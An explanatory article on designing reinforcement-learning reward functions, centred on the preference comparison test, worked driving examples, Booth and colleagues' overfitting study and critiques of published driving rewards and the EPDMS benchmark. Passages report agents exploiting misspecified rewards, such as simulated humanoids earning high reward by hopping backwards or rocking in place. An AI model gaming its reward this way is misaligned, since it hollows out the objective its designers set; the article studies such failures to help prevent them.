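# Checking a reward function against stakeholders' agreed preferences

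## What does it mean for a reward function to prefer one outcome to another?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Its designers supply a reward function, which gives a number to each step the agent takes, instead of spelling out the right behaviour. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. The method has produced strong players of Go, chess and poker, and engineers also use it to cool data centres and fine-tune language models.

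Textbooks mostly take the reward function as given. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) counted four paragraphs in the field's standard textbook that discuss how to design one when no measure of performance exists yet. In practice, someone has to write the reward function, and an agent that optimises a badly written one will learn to do something nobody wanted, and may do it very well. One way to catch the error before training is to work out how the reward function ranks whole courses of events and compare that ranking with what people want. A small driving task can introduce the terms needed for this.

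### A ten-block drive

A car is parked at the kerb, ten blocks from its destination. At each time step, the car is in some *state* (where it is and what is on the road ahead) and takes an *action* (driving one block or staying put). The action leads to a new state, and the reward function assigns the step a *reward*. Suppose that driving a block earns 1, staying put earns 0, and a collision earns −55 and ends the trip. Research systems use much shorter steps, often a tenth of a second, but the arithmetic is the same.

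A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each state, it assigns a probability to each available action. A *trajectory* is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as a drive from start to finish. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards.

The computer scientist Brad Knox uses the returns of three trajectories in a set of lecture slides (Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*). In the first, the car covers all ten blocks and arrives, for a return of 10. In the second, it stays parked for ten steps, for a return of 0. In the third, it covers five blocks and collides with something on the sixth step, for a return of 5 − 55 = −50.

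By return, then, the successful drive comes first, the parked car second and the crash last. That is all it means to say that a reward function "prefers" one trajectory to another. The word is shorthand for a higher return. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, write it as a definition, for trajectories $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ that begin in the same state and have returns $G(\tau_A)$ and $G(\tau_B)$:

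$$\tau_A \succsim \tau_B \iff G(\tau_A) \ge G(\tau_B)$$

where $\succsim$ means "ranks at least as high as".

The numbers have no meaning beyond the ordering. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7, for example, has meaning only through the preferences it refers to. Doubling every reward in the driving task changes the returns to 20, 0 and −100, which leaves their order the same. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the order because, as Knox points out, trajectories can differ in length. If we subtract 20 from the original reward at each step, the successful drive and the parked car, which both last ten steps, have returns of −190 and −200. The crash lasts only six steps, so its return is −170 and it now ranks highest.

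### Discounting

Many tasks also come with a *discount factor*, a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward that arrives $t$ steps after the first counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, so the return becomes

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the reward for the step that begins at time $t$, and the last step begins at time $T$. With $\gamma = 1$ nothing shrinks. The choice can alter the ranking even if nobody touches the rewards:

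| Trajectory | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful drive | 10 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash halfway | −50 | −28.4 | 0.2 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, the crash ranks above staying parked. The five rewards for progress come early and keep much of their value, while the collision comes on the sixth step, so only 1/32 of its penalty counts. A ranking of outcomes therefore depends on both the reward function and the discount factor.

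A discount factor of 0.5 is far lower than anyone would use for driving, but when time steps are short, even a factor close to 1 heavily discounts events less than a minute away. Knox calculates that with steps of a tenth of a second and a factor of 0.99, a reward 23 seconds ahead keeps 10% of its value and one 46 seconds ahead keeps 1%. A collision a minute away would have almost no effect on the discounted total.

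Discount factors have two separate uses. One is part of the task and determines how trajectories rank. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm, which practitioners lower to make learning more stable. Only the first affects what the reward function prefers. Knox advises leaving the task's discount factor at 1 for any task with a natural end, partly because people do not seem to discount outcomes exponentially when they judge them. Tasks that go on forever are harder, since their undiscounted returns may be infinite. Knox and colleagues likewise calculate driving returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers they examined discounted rewards during training. The returns of 10, 0 and −50 are also undiscounted.

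### When the outcome is uncertain

An agent's trajectory depends on other cars as well as its own policy, so the same policy may end in an arrival one day and a collision the next. A policy therefore produces a *trajectory distribution*, or lottery, which is a set of possible trajectories with a probability for each. A reward function and discount factor also rank trajectory distributions, by expected return, which is the average of the trajectories' returns weighted by their probabilities.

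Muslimani and colleagues consider a lottery with a 90% chance of the successful drive and a 10% chance of the crash. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The full ranking is therefore the successful drive (10), the lottery (4), the parked car (0) and the crash (−50). Most people would presumably rather leave the car parked than accept a 10% chance of a crash, so the ranking has a fault that doesn't appear when only the three individual trajectories are compared.

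### Two definitions of alignment

Knox counts a reward function as perfectly aligned when it orders outcome distributions the same way the human stakeholder does. More recently, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) similarly defines human-aligned reward functions as those that "adhere to a given preference ordering over trajectories". *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) evaluates reward functions for pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway driving by how closely their ranking of trajectories follows a reference ranking.

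*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) sets a weaker requirement. It defines a robot as exactly aligned with a person, in a given environment, if the robot's policy is optimal under the person's reward function. A robot that maximises its own reward function meets this definition if every policy that is optimal under that function is also optimal under the person's. Sharing one optimal policy is not enough, because a reward function that gives zero reward for everything makes all policies optimal, including the person's favourite, and an agent trained on it might do anything.

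The two definitions can disagree when a reward function ranks the best outcome first but misorders the others. If we keep 10 for the successful drive but swap the other two returns, the crash gets 0 and the parked car gets −50. The best policy for a car that can reliably complete the trip is still to complete it, so the reward function counts as aligned in the narrower sense, even though it ranks a crash above staying parked. That ranking matters for an agent that has not yet learned to complete the trip. Muslimani and colleagues object to the narrower definition for this reason, since people care about how an agent that learns on the job behaves over its whole lifetime, not only about how it behaves in the end. The ranking also matters if a closed road makes arrival impossible, though Brown and colleagues could fairly reply that their definition is relative to an environment and a closed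 road is a new one.

The narrower definition has some merit if the agent always finds the best policy. Infinitely many reward functions share the same optimal policies, and differences lower in their rankings would never show in that agent's behaviour. But it is a strong assumption that the agent will always find the best policy, and the point of examining a reward function by itself is to avoid assumptions about whatever is later trained on it.

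A reward function can rank single trajectories as the stakeholders do and still not guarantee even the narrower kind of alignment. Returns of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash put the three trajectories in the right order. But if even the best driving policy crashes on one drive in ten, driving has an expected return of 4, so the optimal policy is to drive when people would want the car parked. Matching the stakeholders' preferences over all trajectory distributions guarantees this alignment, because every policy produces one of those distributions.

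A perfect match may also be out of reach for reasons that have nothing to do with careless design. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved exactly which rankings of trajectory distributions some reward function and discount can express, where the reward depends only on the latest step and the discount may vary from step to step. The ranking has to satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical ones that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out for rational choice under risk:

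- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one ranks higher or they tie.
- Transitivity: the ranking contains no cycles.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both sides of a comparison does not change the order.
- Continuity: given a best, a middle and a worst option, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

The fifth concerns time. Adding the same step to the start of two trajectories can change the strength of preference between them only by that step's discount.

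Reward functions of this kind cannot express some ordinary preferences. Suppose a car has two blocks to drive, and its passengers want it to stay in the left lane for both or the right lane for both, but not to weave. The state records which block the car is on but not which lane it used before. For left-left to beat left-right, the left lane must have a higher reward on the second block, but for right-right to beat right-left, the right lane must have a higher reward there. No reward function of this kind can satisfy both requirements, which is a small instance of a general result that Abel and Ho discuss. Adding the current lane to the state is an easy fix here, but someone has to notice the problem first.

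### Whose ranking?

The "people" a reward function ought to satisfy are its *stakeholders*, meaning anyone whose interests the agent's behaviour is supposed to respect. For driving, Knox and colleagues list passengers, the businesses that run taxi and ride-sharing fleets, car makers, regulators, research funders, nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents, and society more broadly. They add that the weight each group deserves will vary between vehicles, and even between places for the same vehicle, because driving cultures differ. Designing a complete reward function would require setting all those weights. It would also require trading off progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, comfort and pollution in a single number.

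Hardly anyone can produce such a number for a given drive, for example by saying what a smooth 25-minute trip with one illegal turn is worth on a scale where a crash is −50. Comparing two drives is easier. Knox and colleagues write that scoring trajectories consistently with utility theory is difficult, but judging one better than another is "sometimes easy". Research on human judgement in other fields suggests a reason. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, explain that absolute scores can be unreliable because each person reads the scale differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't use a scale.

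The evidence that comparing is easier is decent but mixed. Users in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) found pairwise comparisons, with an "About Equal" option, slightly but consistently easier than answering on a scale. But in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), White, Wu and colleagues found that people thought coarse ratings of single trajectories, from "very bad" to "very good", were less demanding and less frustrating than comparisons. One difficulty is that two similar trajectories are hard to tell apart. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that trajectories with too little in common are also difficult to compare. The advantage of comparing therefore depends on the pair, and should be greatest where one trajectory is plainly much worse, such as a crash compared with a parked car.

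Stakeholders are also most likely to agree on those pairs. An *agreed preference* is a judgement, shared by every stakeholder, that one trajectory is better than another. If the passenger, the cyclist and the regulator would each rather see the car parked than crashed, we don't need to decide how much weight to give each of them. Knox and colleagues assume that any appropriate set of stakeholders would have this preference, at least in ordinary circumstances. When there is an agreed preference, the reward function should give the better trajectory the higher return. The preference comparison test checks whether it does.

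Agreed preferences usually rank only some pairs of outcomes. A passenger who is late may favour a fast route past a school, while the residents there may favour the slower main road, so there is no agreed preference between those two drives. This is different from a tie, and Bowling and colleagues also distinguish being indifferent from having no preference. A reward function cannot leave a pair unranked, because it gives each drive a return, and either one return is higher or the two are equal. This is true even if its designers never thought about the school route.

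Many reward functions can therefore fit the same agreed preferences. If the return for a crash changes from −50 to −50,000, arrival still ranks above parking and parking above the crash. But the expected return of the lottery with a one-in-ten chance of a crash drops from 4 to −4,991, far below the return for staying parked.

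## How is the test carried out?

In the preference comparison test, someone picks two trajectories, or courses of events, and establishes that the stakeholders agree on which is better. They then compute the return of each and check that the better trajectory has the higher return. The test doesn't require a trained agent.

Knox's lecture slides give a very short example. A car makes progress for four steps, earning 1 each time, and crashes on the fifth for a reward of −1. Its return is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3. Another car stays parked for the same five steps and has a return of 0. Everyone would prefer the parked car, but the reward function ranks the crash higher. One such pair is enough to show that a reward function is misspecified.

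### Setting up the comparison

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* uses a similar pair: a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues picked it because people so strongly prefer the parked car. A reward function that favours a much worse outcome clearly has a serious flaw, whereas a mismatch alone doesn't show how serious the flaw is.

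Nobody was polled about this pair, and skipping that step seems safe when one of the two options is a certain crash. For closer pairs, the tester has to ask the stakeholders or rely on a body that decides for them, such as a regulator. But a regulator's decision doesn't prove that everyone agrees, so a reward function that conflicts with it has only been shown to depart from the rules.

The next stage is to write down the whole task, including the conditions that end a trip, because the returns depend on these as well as on the rewards and the discount factor. Suppose the task also gives a reward of −0.1 for each time step and −10 for a crash. Without discounting, the five-step crash then has a return of 4 − 10 − 0.5 = −6.5. If a time limit ends the trip after 50 steps, staying parked has a return of −5 and ranks above the crash, as it should. If the limit is 100 steps, staying parked has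 a return of −10 and ranks below the crash, even though the rewards are the same.

The length of a step matters too. If the designers shorten it from one second to a tenth of a second and still give a reward of 1 per step of progress, the total reward for four seconds of driving is 40 instead of 4, while the penalty for the crash applies only once.

Published work often omits some of the reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and step length. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described all four. The team had to get the missing details by writing to the papers' authors.

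### How a mismatch constrains the repair

A failed comparison also gives a bound that any repair must meet. In Knox's example, with a crash penalty of $c$ and no discounting, the crash has a return of $4 - c$. This must be below the parked car's return of 0, so $c$ must be greater than 4.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the four rewards for progress are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439. The crash comes four steps after the first reward, so its penalty counts for 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 of its face value:

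$$3.439 - 0.6561\,c < 0 \iff c > \frac{3.439}{0.6561} \approx 5.24$$

Discounting raises the bound because the crash comes last. For a crash after $n$ steps of progress, the same calculation gives

$$c > \frac{\gamma^{-n} - 1}{1 - \gamma}$$

when $\gamma$ is below 1, and simply $c > n$ when it is 1. The difference becomes enormous on realistic drives. A minute of driving at ten steps a second is 600 steps, so at 1 per step the undiscounted penalty has to exceed 600. With a discount factor of 0.99, it has to exceed about 41,500.

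The bound also applies to only one pair. If a designer raises the penalty to 4.5, a crash after four steps now ranks below staying parked, but a crash after nine steps still has a return of 4.5 and still ranks above staying parked.

Shi and Knox give the general form of this reasoning for reward functions that are weighted sums of measured quantities. Let $x(\tau)$ list the totals of those quantities over a trajectory, and let $w$ list their weights, so that the return is $w \cdot x(\tau)$. If stakeholders prefer $\tau^+$ to $\tau^-$, the weights have to satisfy

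$$w \cdot \big(x(\tau^+) - x(\tau^-)\big) \ge 0$$

Each preference corresponds to a flat boundary in the space of possible weights and rules out everything on one side of it. The driving example has two weights, $w_p$ for a step of progress and $w_c$ for a crash. The parked car's totals are (0, 0) and the crash's are (4, 1), so preferring the parked car to the crash requires $w_c \le -4w_p$. (This version allows a tie, which the test itself does not.) Preferring arrival to staying parked requires $w_p > 0$. Together, these conditions leave a wedge of acceptable weights, which further agreed preferences can only narrow. Within the wedge, only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so halving the reward for progress works as well as doubling the crash penalty.

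Sometimes no choice of weights can match the agreed preferences. Suppose one car hits a bollard and another hits a pedestrian, each after four steps. Both have the totals (4, 1), so they have the same return whatever the weights are. The designer then has to add a new quantity to the reward function, such as injury to people.

### Ties and disputed pairs

Knox has stated the rule behind the test in two ways that are not equivalent. The version in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* runs in both directions: people prefer one trajectory to another if and only if it has the higher return. The rule in Knox's later lecture runs in one direction only. If all human stakeholders agree that one trajectory is preferable to another, it should have the higher return.

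Both versions rule out a reward function that ranks the crash above the parked car. They differ when the stakeholders have no shared preference. Under the two-way rule, every difference in return must correspond to a preference, so two drives that everyone considers equally good must have exactly the same return, and a reward function fails if they differ by even a hundredth of a point. The one-way rule allows the returns of such drives to differ.

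Disputed pairs cause more trouble for the two-way rule. The late passenger favours the fast route past a school, while the residents favour the main road. If "prefer" in the rule means a unanimous preference, the stakeholders prefer neither drive to the other, so the rule requires the two returns to be equal. Suppose a third drive also takes the main road but gives a slightly smoother ride. Everyone prefers it to the ordinary main-road drive, but the passenger still prefers the school route and the residents still don't. The school route's return would then have to equal the returns of both main-road drives, but the smoother one must have a higher return than the other, so no reward function can satisfy the rule.

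The two-way rule therefore works only against a complete ranking. Knox and colleagues introduce it that way, for preferences that come from a single person or from a "decision system among multiple stakeholders", which would settle the dispute over the school somehow. But in their short summary of the test, they give a one-way rule, that the reward function should agree where there is human consensus. The one-way rule is the right one for agreed preferences, though it can't check the reward function on disputed pairs.

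Knox and James MacGlashan returned to the subject in a 2024 workshop paper, *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives*. According to Muslimani and colleagues, who build on it, the paper describes methods for identifying misalignment and outlines its common causes. They add that it offers only two possible verdicts, that a reward function is misaligned or that no misalignment has been found.

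### Conditions for a fair comparison

The returns should use the task's own discount factor, not the learning algorithm's. Knox reports that the algorithm's discount factor is rarely above 0.99 in papers on deep reinforcement learning, and he has seen none above 0.999. Using the wrong one can change the test's result. With a crash penalty of 5 and no discounting, the crash in the example has a return of −1 and ranks below the parked car. With the algorithm's discount factor at 0.9, its return is 3.439 − 3.281 = 0.158 and it ranks above the parked car.

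The reward function passes on this pair because the task is undiscounted. But an agent trained with a discount factor of 0.9 learns from a ranking that puts the crash first, so the second calculation is still a useful check on the training set-up. In practice, the task's discount factor and the one used in training are hard to keep apart. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that the discount factor is formally part of the task, but that people typically choose it to give the algorithm a workable horizon.

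The returns should also use the rewards the agent actually receives. Some learning algorithms clip rewards to keep learning stable, replacing any value outside a fixed range, often −1 to 1, with the nearest limit. Knox's example is a reward function that gives −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. After clipping to that range, the collision penalty is only as large as the reward for arriving. Clipping can also undo a repair. If a designer raises the crash penalty in the four-step example from 1 to 50, the crash has a return of −46 before clipping, but the agent still receives −1 for it, so the return is still 3.

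Finally, the two trajectories should begin in the same state, because an agent doesn't choose where it starts. A car that starts one block from its destination can earn at most 1 for progress, while one that starts ten blocks away can earn 10, and this difference doesn't reflect how well either car drives. This is presumably why Muslimani and colleagues define the ranking of single trajectories only for those that share a start state. There is also a mathematical reason, which concerns reward shaping.

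### Reward shaping and the start state

Reward shaping adds reward to guide learning rather than to measure success, and it can easily change which behaviour a reward function ranks highest. Knox describes a grid in which the agent earns 1 for every move towards a goal and 0 for any other move. An agent that walks straight to a goal five cells away gets a return of 5, but one that steps back and forth for a hundred moves gets 50.

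One kind of shaping, called potential-based, avoids this problem. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the agent receives extra reward for moving to a state with a higher one:

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the grid, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, a step towards the goal then adds 1 to the reward and a step away subtracts 1, so going back and forth adds nothing overall.

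The effect on a whole trajectory follows from adding up the extra rewards. The step at time $t$ contributes $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$, and the next step subtracts exactly the same amount. Everything cancels except the two ends:

$$G'(\tau) = G(\tau) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma^{T+1}\Phi(s_{T+1})$$

If the trajectory goes on forever, with a discount factor below 1 and potentials that stay within some limit, the last term shrinks to zero. If the trajectory ends, the designer can remove that term by setting the potential of every final state to zero, including one where a time limit ends the trip. What remains is

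$$G'(\tau) = G(\tau) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Two trajectories from the same start state lose the same amount, so their order cannot change.

Potential shaping can reverse the order of two trajectories' returns if they start in different states. Suppose one trajectory starts at kerb X and has a return of 10, while another starts at kerb Y and has a return of 4. With a potential of 8 at X and 0 at Y, the shaped returns are 2 and 4. A preference comparison test would therefore give opposite results before and after shaping, even though shaping doesn't change how an agent should drive from either kerb.

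Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this kind of shaping in 1999 and showed that it preserves the optimal policy. For tasks that go on forever, Muslimani and colleagues proved the stronger result that every potential-based shaping function preserves the order of two trajectory distributions if and only if both have the same start-state probabilities. Half of the proof applies the cancellation above to expected returns. The other half shows how to build a potential that reverses the order whenever the probabilities differ. Suppose one lottery's expected return is 6 higher than another's, and it starts at kerb X 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the other. A potential of 35 at X and 0 everywhere else takes 24.5 off the first lottery's expected return and 17.5 off the second's, so the first is now 1 lower.

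The test can include or omit potential-based shaping, provided that the start states match. It must include other kinds of shaping if it is meant to check the reward the agent will learn from. Knox recommends writing the unshaped reward function separately and adding any shaping afterwards, so that designers can test what they want before adding hints about how to achieve it.

### What the test replaces

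Most designers judge a reward function by training an agent on it. If they dislike its behaviour, they adjust the rewards and train again until the agent behaves well enough. Booth and colleagues asked 24 experienced practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92% had used this kind of trial and error. All eight driving research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had used it too.

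The method appeals because people ultimately care about behaviour. But good behaviour in one training run is evidence about the reward function, algorithm and settings together. A badly wrong reward function can still produce a decent agent if the algorithm never finds the behaviour that scores best, and a sound one can look bad if the algorithm learns poorly. Someone who adjusts the rewards until one combination works may end up with a reward function that works only with that algorithm and those settings, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting.

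The researchers studied this in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Because the true goal is known, the researchers could score any trained agent without using the rewards it had learned from.

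They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, ten agents for each function and setting, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the true task. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. The rankings were barely correlated, at 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward function scored between 5,000 and 20,000 at a discount factor of 0.99 and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8. In a smaller comparison of four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions, the highest correlation was 0.25.

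These scores accumulate throughout training, so they reflect both how fast an agent learns and how well it ends up behaving. Some of the disagreement is therefore about learning speed. It is still evidence against trial and error, because a designer who watches a training run sees the same mixture.

The researchers also gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. All had research experience with reinforcement learning or had passed an in-depth course on it, and most were doctoral students. They tried about four reward functions on average. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning they had earlier tried and rejected a function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a function that scored 138,092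 with one of these algorithms and submitted another that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. This is a fairly loose criterion for overfitting, since a function could be the best choice overall and still do much worse than an earlier attempt with one of the three algorithms.

Another result is harder to dispute because it doesn't depend on the luck of training. The researchers computed near-optimal policies for the submitted reward functions, and in 53% of cases the policy failed at the true task in at least one layout of food and water. The participants' spoken comments suggest why. Most of them (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a number to match, without working out what those numbers would add up to over time.

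In a task where the agent should avoid hunger, one participant gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The optimal policy under these sensible-looking rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever. A preference comparison would have exposed the problem without any training. If the food is nine steps from the water, an agent that walks there hungry, spends five steps fed, and walks back hungry and thirsty gets a return of 9 × 0.3 + 5 × 1 − 9 × 1 = −1.3. An agent that stands by the water for the same 23 steps, hungry but not thirsty, gets a higher return of 23 × 0.3 = 6.9, even though it never eats.

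Booth and colleagues' results show that trial and error, the usual method, is unreliable even for a reward function of four numbers. They tested only one task and did not compare trial and error with the preference comparison test, so their results don't show that designers who compare trajectories would do better.

Language models now do much of the trial and error in designing reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes reward functions as code, trains agents on them and revises the code based on the results. In one round of one such method, Eureka, the model wrote eight reward functions for a task in which a robot arm has to press a button. After a million training steps on each, the agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%, and Eureka kept the best reward function for revision.

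Because this training takes a lot of compute, some methods screen the candidate reward functions before training. CARD, for example, keeps trajectories from earlier rounds and checks whether each new reward function ranks the successful ones above the failures. This is the preference comparison test with a record of success in place of the stakeholders' judgement, so it can only be as good as the definition of success. CARD did not consistently outperform the other methods on benchmark scores, but that comparison did not measure agreement with anyone's preferences.

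Those scores can themselves be wrong. In one study of simulated humanoid robots that had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two raters, who were also authors, judged the movement of all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both earned comparable rewards. Computing the return of such a trajectory beforehand could have revealed the fault without training any agents.

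## What has the test found?

Researchers have found mismatches with people's preferences in reward functions from published driving research, in the scores now used to rank driving systems, and in the reward models that help train language models. How much those mismatches mean depends on how the researchers picked the pairs to compare and whose preferences they used. Those preferences ranged from a judgement hardly anyone would dispute to one person's opinion.

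### Nine reward functions for driving

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* covers 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving: all 13 that Knox and colleagues could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six from respected venues devoted to driving. The team studied ten of the 19 closely and could estimate returns for nine. In the tenth paper's task, a collision appears to be impossible. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the halfway crash a higher return than the parked car.

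One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its reward at each step adds up five changes since the previous step:

$$r = \Delta d - 2\,(\Delta o + \Delta s) - 0.00002\,\Delta c + 0.05\,\Delta v$$

Here $d$ is the distance covered towards the goal in metres, $v$ is speed in km/h, $c$ is collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1, $s$ is the share of the car on the sidewalk, and $o$ is the share in the other lane. Because every term is a change, the return depends only on the total change over the drive.

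Knox and colleagues assumed a route of 1 km and a speed of 60 km/h. A car that covers 500 m, leaves its lane completely and wrecks itself has a return of

$$500 + 0.05 \times 60 - 0.00002 \times 1 - 2 \times 1 \approx 501$$

The parked car has a return of 0 and the successful drive has a return of 1,003. Wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002 points, which is what the car gains by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. For the crash to rank below the parked car, the weight on damage would have to be more than 501, about 25 million times its actual value. Even if damage were measured on a larger scale, a reading of 50,000 would subtract only one point.

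The other six failures also have wide margins:

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original driving task | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Town driving with turn commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Town driving with planned manoeuvres | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
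| Town driving with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

All seven reward functions give the car points steadily while it drives well, whether for speed, distance or keeping clear of obstacles. Most subtract a fixed amount for a collision, which the points for driving soon exceed. In the task with turn commands, for example, a car loses 1,100 points for hitting a vehicle after one second in the oncoming lane, but gains 1,200 in two seconds of travelling at 60 km/h.

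Neither of the two reward functions that passed rewards the car for moving. One, for crossing an intersection, gives −0.01 per time step, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. The crash has a return of −10.1, while a car that waits out the 20-second limit gets −1. The other, for driving through crowds, subtracts a little for each time step and each acceleration, and at least 500 for a collision. A car that stays parked until the two-minute limit loses only 120.

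These were also the only two of the ten closely studied papers in which Knox and colleagues found no reward shaping. Two cases are too few to prove much, and some of the shaping in the other papers, such as penalties for leaving the lane, actually lowers the return of a crash. But the pattern fits the arithmetic. (Both functions still failed a stricter test of how much risk they accept.)

### How solid is seven out of nine?

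Knox and colleagues had to fill in details that the papers left out. They assumed that the driving before the crash was nearly faultless, which raises the crash's return, and they used a 1 km route when they could not estimate the real length. Neither choice matters much with margins this wide. Leaving out discounting doesn't matter either, because all nine verdicts stay the same if we apply the discount factor reported for each paper to the same trajectories.

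The choice of tasks matters more. One of the seven failures is a racing game whose reward function has no collision penalty. Players may well prefer a race that ends in a crash to one that never starts, so there may be no agreed preference for the reward function to violate. Without the game, six of the remaining eight fail. The highway task has a different problem. Stopping on a highway is dangerous, so Knox and colleagues treated "parked" as never sending the car out and gave that a return of 0.

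The researchers did not calculate returns for the other nine papers in the survey, but after reading those reward functions, they thought a similar proportion would fail. The survey first appeared in 2021, so it covers an early period of the field and doesn't show how often newer reward functions fail.

Knox and colleagues assumed that people prefer the parked car and did not poll anyone, but people are more likely to share this preference than any other in this section.

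A failed test does not mean that the trained cars crashed on purpose. In every row of the table, the successful drive ranks first, so an agent that can finish the route has no reason to crash. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had noticed such behaviour and adjusted the rewards until it stopped. It is hard to tell whether bad reward functions or poor learning caused the collisions that did happen, because most of the papers with shaped rewards evaluated their agents by measures other than return.

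### Scores that rank driving systems today

The same comparison works for any rule that gives a whole trajectory a number. One such rule is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which is widely used to evaluate driving software. It belongs to NAVSIM, a benchmark in which the software plans about four seconds of driving in a scene recorded on real roads. EPDMS gives the plan several sub-scores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

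$$\text{EPDMS} = \left(\prod_{m \in \text{pen}} s_m\right) \cdot \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{avg}} w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in \text{avg}} w_m}$$

The first group covers collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. These sub-scores multiply the rest, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. Progress therefore cannot make up for a collision, although it could under the seven failed reward functions. The second group is a weighted average of time to collision, progress, lane keeping and two measures of comfort.

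The problem is with the second group. The lane-keeping score drops from 1 to 0 if the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, whatever the reason. The progress score is the distance the car covers divided by the distance a reference planner would cover, regardless of why the car is slow.

Suppose a truck has stopped in the lane. One plan moves over to pass it, with a progress score of 0.9 and a lane-keeping score of 0. Another stays in the lane behind it, with 0.6 for progress and 1 for lane keeping. If all other sub-scores are perfect and the five weights are equal, passing the truck scores (0.9 + 0 + 3)/5 = 0.78 and waiting scores (0.6 + 1 + 3)/5 = 0.92. In general, waiting wins whenever

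$$w_{\text{lane}} > w_{\text{progress}} \times (\text{difference in progress})$$

Most drivers would pass the truck if they had room. Even the trained human drivers whose trips make up NAVSIM average 0.90 on its test scenes, and they score lowest on lane keeping and progress, at 0.87 each.

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) used those low scores to find scenes where EPDMS might be wrong. They assembled 5,730 pairs, each with the recorded human drive and an alternative for the same scene, and held back 1,166 for testing. In 663 of the test pairs, one drive keeps its lane and the other leaves it but makes clearly more progress. In the remaining 503, the human drive is slow, the alternative is clearly faster and every other sub-score is perfect.

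EPDMS gave the higher score to the preferred drive in 41.4% of the test pairs, which is worse than chance. Much of this is due to how the researchers built the pairs. In the 503 pairs that differ only in progress, EPDMS has to score the faster drive higher. The faster drive was the preferred one in 199 of them, so EPDMS could only be right in 40%. By subtraction, it was right in about 43% of the lane-keeping pairs. These figures show that EPDMS goes wrong in recognisable situations, but they don't measure how often it goes wrong in ordinary driving, because Song and colleagues looked for scenes where the score was already suspect.

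The preferences in *DriveCritic* are also weak evidence of agreement. Its main author, who has more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving, labelled the whole test set alone and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. Song and colleagues did not measure whether other people would give the same answers, and they list this as a limitation.

### Can a learned judge do better?

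Song and colleagues also trained a model to replace the fixed rules. It takes camera images, a map and the two sub-scores as input and predicts which drive is better. Its predictions matched the annotator's choices on 76.0% of the test pairs, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5 without special training.

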